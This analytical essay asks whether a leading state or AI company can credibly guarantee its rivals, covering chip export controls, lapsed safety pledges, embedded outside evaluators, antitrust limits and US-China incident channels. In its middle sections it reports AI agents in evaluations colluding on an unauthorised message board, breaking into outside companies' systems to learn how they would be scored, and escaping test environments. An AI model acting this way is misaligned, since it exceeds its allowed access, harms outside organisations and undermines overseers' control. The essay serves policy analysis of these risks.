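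The rules about who may buy can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia that already could not buy American AI chips, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, two days before it was due to take effect. Most countries in the middle group were probably pleased, but they had also learned that the terms on which they could buy chips might change after an American election.

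Defenders of sharing can answthat cutting off customers, or threatening to, pushes them to build replacements, which weakens the supplier's power over them. In 2019 the United States restricted sales to Huawei, and the Chinese company lost Google's services for its phones. It responded by developing its own operating system and investing more in its own chips. Russia began building an alternative to SWIFT in 2014, after Western politicians talked of cutting Russia off. A supplier that wants to keep its customers therefore has reason to use its power sparingly. But replacements take years and are often worse, so the risk of losing customers will deter a patient government more than one that needs to win the current dispute.

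Suppliers can also depend on others. The United States needs chips from TSMC in Taiwan and chip-making machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold these supplies to bargain for a share of control over AGI. China has leverage too because it dominates the refining of rare earths, metals that many electronic products and weapons need. When it tightened its export controls on them in 2025, it obtained a truce in which Washington suspended some of its own restrictions. A promise of supply is easier to believe when each side can cut the other off, but the laggard's protection then comes from its own ability to retaliate rather than from the leader's guarantee.

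A leader could avoid the objection by giving away models that customers run on their own computers. No government can switch off a model that another country has downloaded, or read the questions people ask it there. The leader would also be unable to enforce safety rules on the model's use, so this works only for models it would be willing to let anyone use for any purpose. China's developers already release strong models of this kind, so the United States would gain little by offering Beijing more of them.

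China is short of advanced chips, so offering it chips would work better than offering access. A chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working if relations break down, and Washington can't disable it unless it contains the kind of hidden switch that Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of building. A steady supply of chips would therefore allow China to return to the race, as Stafford and Trager's bargain requires. It would also help China win, which is why the United States has spent years restricting chip sales.

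## Can a leading company be the guarantor among its competitors?

AI companies fear much the same things from their rivals as states do. A company that holds back a model for safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a company that lets outsiders watch it train models may lose its methods to a rival. A dominant developer could in principle guarantee the others against both losses, but companies overtake each other much faster than countries do.

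### How long does a company stay ahead?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. After its release in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and typically lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

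A company's lead can last longer than a model's, because the next top model may come from the same company. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, and it scored higher. But the leading companies' scores are very close. Models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in February 2026 scored 155.9, 155.6 and 155.1. In June, OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, but Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each was about 158 to 170, too wide to tell which company was ahead. The United States has a much steadier lead, since Epoch AI finds that every model to reach the frontier since 2023 was American.

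A short lead limits how much a company can improve safety by slowing down on its own. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. A company seven weeks ahead cannot provide that much time. If it stopped for three months while its rivals carried on, it would restart about six weeks behind them.

Most other parts of a guarantee weaken too. A company can't credibly threaten to punish a cheating rival that may overtake it next month, and its offer to supply a better model loses its value once the rival has one just as good. Restraint is the exception, because a company that expects to fall behind soon has a selfish reason to want rules that bind whoever is ahead. Suppose two companies take turns leading, and whichever leads can exploit its position to gain 3 while the other loses 5. If each does so once,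 both end up with a net loss of 2, so both would prefer a rule against exploitation.

The company that is ahead today would have to obey the rule first and trust its rival to do the same when the rival is ahead. The argument therefore fails if today's leader thinks its next model will speed up its own research so much that nobody can catch up.

### What became of earlier promises?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It suggested that this might apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

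A rival could not safely rely on this. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, and OpenAI set no penalty for deciding wrongly. The promise also applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it doesn't restrain OpenAI as the leader. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had begun to build its own successors across the industry, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing.

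Anthropic's promise was about its own conduct. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development of models for which it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This change is defensible, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But on Epoch AI's scores, no company had a significant lead in the months that followed, so the new condition would rarely be met. The old pledge tied Anthropic's hands with reputation as the only penalty, and that penalty was evidently too small to stop the company from revising the pledge, though it did so openly.

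Employees then put pressure on both companies. In an open letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies called for the ability to slow frontier AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, comparing the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The companies gave up very little by endorsing the letter, since neither had to slow down unless the other did.

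Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with government support where the law requires it.
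3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators. This does not slow a company down much, so Anthropic was promising verification but not yet restraint. Starting with verification was sensible, because no company would agree to a speed limit without some way to check that its rivals were obeying it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed and that his company would do the same.

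In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects one company to influence the rest through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is easier to start than a guarantee because it doesn't require anyone to trust Anthropic. But Amodei admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals will copy Anthropic's speed along with its safety practices, and that by Amodei's own account Anthropic could set an example from second place.

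### Are the outside evaluators in place?

They are, though on very different terms at the two companies.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun admitting a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined secrets. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

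These terms took some bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites sources who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports.

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot projects with four organisations.

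| Evaluator | Host | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Its findings, with narrow redactions it can dispute |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, over four months | Two reports, after redactions |
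| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring systems | Its findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Its findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Lessons from the work as it proceeds |

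Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and an effort to do well on a test led OpenAI's models to misbehave in July. The work in the table is therefore useful, but it isn't what Altman promised. Evaluators can talk freely only with approved staff, and none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and considers the evaluators well chosen, but concludes that the pilots fall short of the pledge.

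One of OpenAI's terms shows how much control a host company can keep over what evaluators publish, even without a veto. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The team may publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, the team may report the refusal, so readers would know that something was left out but not what it was.

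Evaluators' financial ties are another weakness. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR comes close to that standard, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, falls further short because Anthropic will pay for its work and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

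For competitors, the most important question may be whether the same evaluators can work at both companies. METR has agreements with both, so it could eventually tell whether they are keeping to a shared standard. But the companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, and Reuters reports that they have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Separate teams would protect secrets better, but no individual could compare the two companies firsthand.

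Even the METR team at Anthropic would give a competitor only part of a guarantee. It can report if Anthropic ignores its own safety rules, but it cannot make Anthropic slow down. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### How have competitors actually cooperated?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models for the tests, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, and that its own reasoning models answered more but made more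 mistakes.

Each company let a rival publish unflattering results about it, which is rare in most industries. But neither risked much, because anyone could already use these models and neither company opened its training process. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said that access for safety tests could continue. The two companies could evidently maintain this narrow form of cooperation during a commercial dispute.

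AI companies share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and dangerous new abilities. This exchange needs little trust because a company gains from learning about an attack that is likely to hit it next. The members don't have to reveal how they build their models, and a member that keeps a warning to itself faces no serious penalty.

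Companies have also offered something close to protection. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws. It gave access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The group included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI. In September OpenAI also restricted the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to selected testers.

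Defenders, including some of the company's competitors, benefited from this. But the company chooses whom to protect, and the protection ends when another developer releases a comparable model to everyone. If rivals are typically seven weeks behind, defenders have about seven weeks. A longer head start would require the other developers to hold back their models too.

### Can a company vouch for its own systems?

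In Patell and Guest's game, a leader knows whether it is restrained and decides whether to exploit its lead. The incidents of 2026 revealed a different problem. A company can sincerely promise not to attack anyone and then find that its software has attacked someone.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents also breached Modal Labs. According to METR's report of 26 August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

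Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and it then moved to contain them. If a rival had accused OpenAI on 17 July of a deliberate attack, OpenAI could have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong.

Outsiders could not fully settle the matter afterwards either. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI, eventually extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Adding investigators is easier than finding a reliable way to understand what hundreds of cooperating agents are doing,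 and one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, admitted that good methods are lacking.

It later emerged that OpenAI's agents had also hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from badly configured test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, during evaluations going back to April. Amodei treats these incidents as failures of the whole industry, and worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

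A company that runs many evaluations would find it difficult to promise that none will attack an outsider. Suppose it runs 10,000 a year and each has a one in 5,000 chance of doing so. The chance of at least one attack is about 86%. A penalty would encourage the company to be more careful, but it couldn't prevent attacks the company doesn't know how to stop. A realistic guarantee would cover what the company can control, such as cutting off an escaped system quickly, telling the victim and paying for the damage.

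Incidents like these also strengthen the case for giving outside evaluators access during training. Before 2026, outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

### What can only a government do?

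If the leading companies agreed to slow down together, they might break American competition law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers whether the law would prevent the coordinated and verified pause that Anthropic raised as a possibility in June.

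Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is dangerous. AI companies could argue that their agreement concerned public safety and not prices, but the engineers also defended their ban on safety grounds.

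How much legal risk companies face depends on what they agree to. *Coordinated Pausing* compares four ways for developers to stop when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities:

- Each developer decides for itself, under pressure from the public.
- The developers agree in advance on the conditions under which all of them will pause.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, who agree to pause if any of the models fails.
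- The law requires every developer to run the tests and to pause when it finds dangerous abilities.

Acting alone carries the least legal risk but is also the least reliable option. An agreement, with or without an auditor, gives each company more reason to expect the others to stop, which also makes it look more like a cartel. A legal requirement removes that problem because the companies would be obeying the government rather than each other. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer would not prevent customers or smaller rivals from suing.

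Competition law also affects enforcement. Unlike rival states, companies can turn to a court to enforce their contracts. In principle, OpenAI and Anthropic could each deposit several billion dollars and forfeit the money if they broke an agreed limit, which would give both a strong incentive to comply. But courts will not enforce an agreement that breaks competition law, and American courts also generally refuse to enforce contractual payments meant to punish one party rather than compensate the other. Without a court, a company that is cheated can do little except retaliate by cheating too, which ends the agreement.

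No company can promise to resist its own government. In September, Washington asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testing institute, which showed that a government can interrupt the supply of models. A government can also press a company to drop its limits on how its models are used. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the government moved to exclude it from defence work as a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. Accepting a large loss to keep the two bans was better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than any statement could be, but a foreign rival would still notice that the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

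### Could the White House accord or state laws do the job?

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

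Unlike a promise from the leading company, the accord applies to all the main American developers, whoever is ahead. But it has no penalties, and it doesn't specify what an auditor must be allowed to see, so all six companies that signed it can claim to be keeping it. It may also have made it easier for OpenAI to abandon a stronger promise. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access.

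State laws are less flexible and have more force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027. The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported both laws and an Illinois bill, SB 315, but that Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for dangers in four areas, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and a federal agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

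An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July might not count as a loss-of-control incident under California's law, because the definition requires death or injury and that attack hurt nobody. The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a millionth of the trillion-dollar valuations that Reuters says the leading companies are seeking. A lawsuit like California's against OpenAI could cost a company far more, and the court could also force it to reveal information.

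Amodei's proposals for a federal law would come closest to replacing a company's guarantee. They include embedded evaluators, mandatory audits, a limit on how far AI may improve itself without human involvement, and rules on the general pace of progress. If Congress adopted them, no company would have to trust the leader, because all would face the same inspectors and punishment. A company could then slow down without falling behind its competitors. But Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

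An American law would also bind only companies that operate in the United States. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but Chinese developers lag by only seven months on average, so China would probably take the lead if American developers slowed down that much and Chinese ones did not. He would prevent this by denying China chips, as in his entente, and by guarding American models against theft and copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The plan would treat competitors in America equally and tighten restrictions on Chinese developers' supplies. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

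## Can rivals cooperate on AI without a guarantor?

Rivals have sometimes cooperated without a higher authority to enforce the bargain. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod attributed this to repeated interaction. British and German units that faced each other for months in the trenches of the First World War often held their fire, because each could retaliate the next day.

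Suppose two governments exchange information every year, and each gains 3 from an honest exchange. A government that takes the other's information and gives nothing back gains 5, but the exchanges then end. It therefore gains more by staying honest if it expects at least one more exchange after this one, since two honest exchanges bring 6. If cheating brought 40 instead of 5, it would need to expect at least 13 more exchanges for honesty to be the better choice.

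Keohane's argument that institutions can outlast the dominant power that created them doesn't apply here, because no dominant power creates the institution in this case. The Cold War is a better guide. The United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements about accidents that both feared, and two of those agreements are natural models for AI.

### What did the hotline do?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a settlement. Before the Americans had answered, a second message arrived with tougher terms.

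On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. Each side supplied machines for the other's capital and made the coding tapes for its own messages, so neither had to reveal a secret cipher. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each government promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour by sending passages of literature and other harmless text.

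The agreement did not require either government to send messages, answer them or tell the truth, and it did not limit weapons, so neither side risked much by signing it.

Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the hotline in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin that the American aircraft heading towards it were only going to investigate. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but not their orders, and the hotline was meant to convey that kind of information. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten action, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

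In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used the hotline between Washington and Moscow to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter considered false. The hotline sped up messages, whether they were reassurances, threats or lies, but nobody can show that it prevented a war.

The 1963 agreement had provided only a hotline. In September 1971, the two governments signed an agreement on accidental nuclear war that specified when to use it. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it.

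### How did two hostile navies avoid collisions?

American and Soviet warships followed and harassed each other throughout the 1960s. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the sea, killing its crew.

Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, ships of each navy had to:

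- keep clear of the other's formations and follow the international rules against collisions;
- stay far enough away, when watching the other's ships, not to endanger or obstruct them;
- avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns, missiles or torpedo tubes;
- signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together.

The two navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss incidents. They did not limit the number of their ships or weapons, or ban spying on each other. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, so captains still had to use their judgement. The rules did not cover submerged submarines.

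Sean Lynn-Jones concluded in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents became less frequent, although violations continued. The two fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the October 1973 Arab-Israeli war without a clash, and the navies continued their annual meetings after the invasion of Afghanistan had ended many other contacts. Détente probably accounts for some of the early improvement, but not for the meetings of the 1980s.

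The agreement suited both navies because it didn't affect the balance of power and a captain could usually see at once whether the other ship was complying. It failed when one side wanted a confrontation, as in February 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed.

The United States and China adopted similar rules in 2014 and 2015, with less success. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 dangerous Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China objects to American surveillance flights, so it may see some danger as a useful way to discourage them. A shared interest in avoiding accidents is therefore not enough to make such rules work if one side benefits from the risk.

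### What did Washington and Beijing agree in 2026?

The White House's September fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. China's State Council issued a nearly identical text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

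The two governments therefore confirmed the same two steps, which is a firmer basis than one side's recollection of a conversation. Beijing also called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

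Neither government accepted any limit on its AI. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

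On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a larger agenda in which he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

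### Did Xi agree to human involvement in military decisions?

Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation aimed at controlling or suppressing AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

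Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

China's official account does not confirm this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI "always" under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military decisions. Xi had used much the same language at the White House in September, so this is not evidence of a new concession in Shenzhen. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times described the summit in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

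Bessent was with Trump in Shenzhen, so his report deserves some weight, and Beijing may have left a private understanding out of its account. But he gave CNBC more than one version, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to launching a "major military operation". A ship's gun that shoots down incoming drones automatically would violate the first version but not the second. Neither government can reliably keep the promise, or accuse the other of breaking it, until they agree on which version they made.

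Xi and President Joe Biden made an earlier, clearer commitment in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow and nobody could verify compliance, but both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

Even the broader rule would do little to reassure a laggard about a leader's growing power, though it would reduce the danger of a machine starting a war by accident. The rule would still allow a president to order a first strike planned and carried out by AI, because a human would have made the decision.

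### Who would answer the call?

Public documents do not specify who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what either government would have to do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out most of these gaps in September, and EconoTimes reported on 17 November that they remained. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards supplied the missing details. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

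A practical worry with China is that nobody will answer a hotline. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior official for Asia, complained in 2021 that an existing hotline had rung in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China may have wanted time to decide on its position, or it may have been showing displeasure. The 1963 US-Soviet hotline agreement partly addressed this problem by requiring each government to pass messages to its leader, but it did not require a reply.

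Experts interviewed by VOA propose different triggers for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would expect one when an autonomous AI agent enters computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

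The choice of trigger matters because the well-known incidents of 2026 hurt nobody. Triolo's rule would cover an American model that broke into a Chinese government website, as one of OpenAI's models did in Australia in June, but Chan's rule might not. If Triolo's rule covered every trivial intrusion, though, officials would receive so many alerts that they might miss an important one. The two sides could use both rules, with technical staff exchanging routine notices and leaders hearing only about serious harm or a threat to military systems.

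A government also can't report what its companies have not told it. Triolo notes that each country would first need to require its major developers to report serious incidents. Even that would not be enough if a developer doesn't know about an incident. OpenAI, for example, took a week to find that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

A rival may not believe the warning either. Christopher LaRoche fears that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack, according to EconoTimes's description of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A government that attacked deliberately would also have reason to call it an accident, so a denial alone is weak evidence.

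A warning is more convincing if it helps the victim stop the damage. Suppose AI agents from an American company disable a Chinese port, and Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered it. Washington then sends the addresses of the computers running the agents and instructions for shutting them out. If a government would send such help after 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, Beijing should lower its estimate to 10%. The 1971 nuclear agreement required the owner of a weapon to try to make it harmless, and an AI agreement could include a similar duty. The sender would give up some secrecy, since the instructions might reveal weaknesses in its company's systems.

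### What do the new chip limits do to the bargain?

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules that further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. They cover remote access to certain chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Export controls on the chips had not fully stopped Chinese companies from using American hardware, because they could rent computing power in data centres abroad. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remains the most advanced one China can buy under licence, and that Chinese customers have ordered few.

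China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could restrict exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium, since its suspension of an export ban on them was due to expire in late November. Its trade truce with the United States also ends in January. Bessent's Treasury helped draft the new chip limits while he was preparing the AI dialogue.

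In public he argued that competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This position is reasonable for a government that wants both warnings about accidents and an advantage over its rival. But it would be hard to combine with a promise of supply, or a promise that the leader won't use its advantage against those who cooperate.

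| Part of a guarantee | What the 2026 arrangement contains |
|---|---|
| Protection | Nothing that either government has published |
| Restraint | A limit on autonomous military action, according to Bessent but not China's account |
| Supply | Possibly testing practices, as Bessent expected. Chips are becoming harder for China to obtain |
| Warning, which is not part of a guarantee | An incident channel, on terms that neither government has published |

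The arrangement therefore mostly offers warning. That may be partly why it lasts, since China would still want to hear about escaped American agents even under a tighter chip limit. It is mildly encouraging that Xi went ahead with the meeting only three days after the restrictions. But he also wanted to prevent further controls and preserve the trade truce, so the meeting doesn't show how the incident channel would fare if relations broke down.

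Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the relationship may not support much more than the September results. According to VOA, he told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A moderate gap like this could make a technology-sharing bargain possible, but the new rules move American policy away from one.

### Could the threat of sabotage replace a guarantee?

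*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a harsher form of cooperation called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI.

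Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a laggard has good reason to attack before a rival finishes building superintelligence, because it would lose whether or not the rival could control the system. The laggard could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack power supplies or cooling systems with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centres. A leader that expects this should hold back. They think rivals can already carry out much of this sabotage, so they regard Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a description of the present as well as a proposal.

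States could make the threat of sabotage steadier by agreeing on which projects would justify it, explaining their steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities. They could also use inspections to show that their projects are harmless. If all this worked, the laggard would not need a promise of restraint, because it could enforce restraint itself. As in Stafford and Trager's bargain, the injured party would impose the penalty.

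The threat of sabotage deters a bid for dominance only if sabotage is likely enough. Suppose that, compared with holding back, a leader gains 50 from a successful bid and loses 20 from a sabotaged one. The leader holds back only if the chance of successful sabotage is at least 50/70, or about 71%. To reach that threshold, a rival whose attacks succeed 80% of the time would have to detect about 89% of bids early enough to attack.

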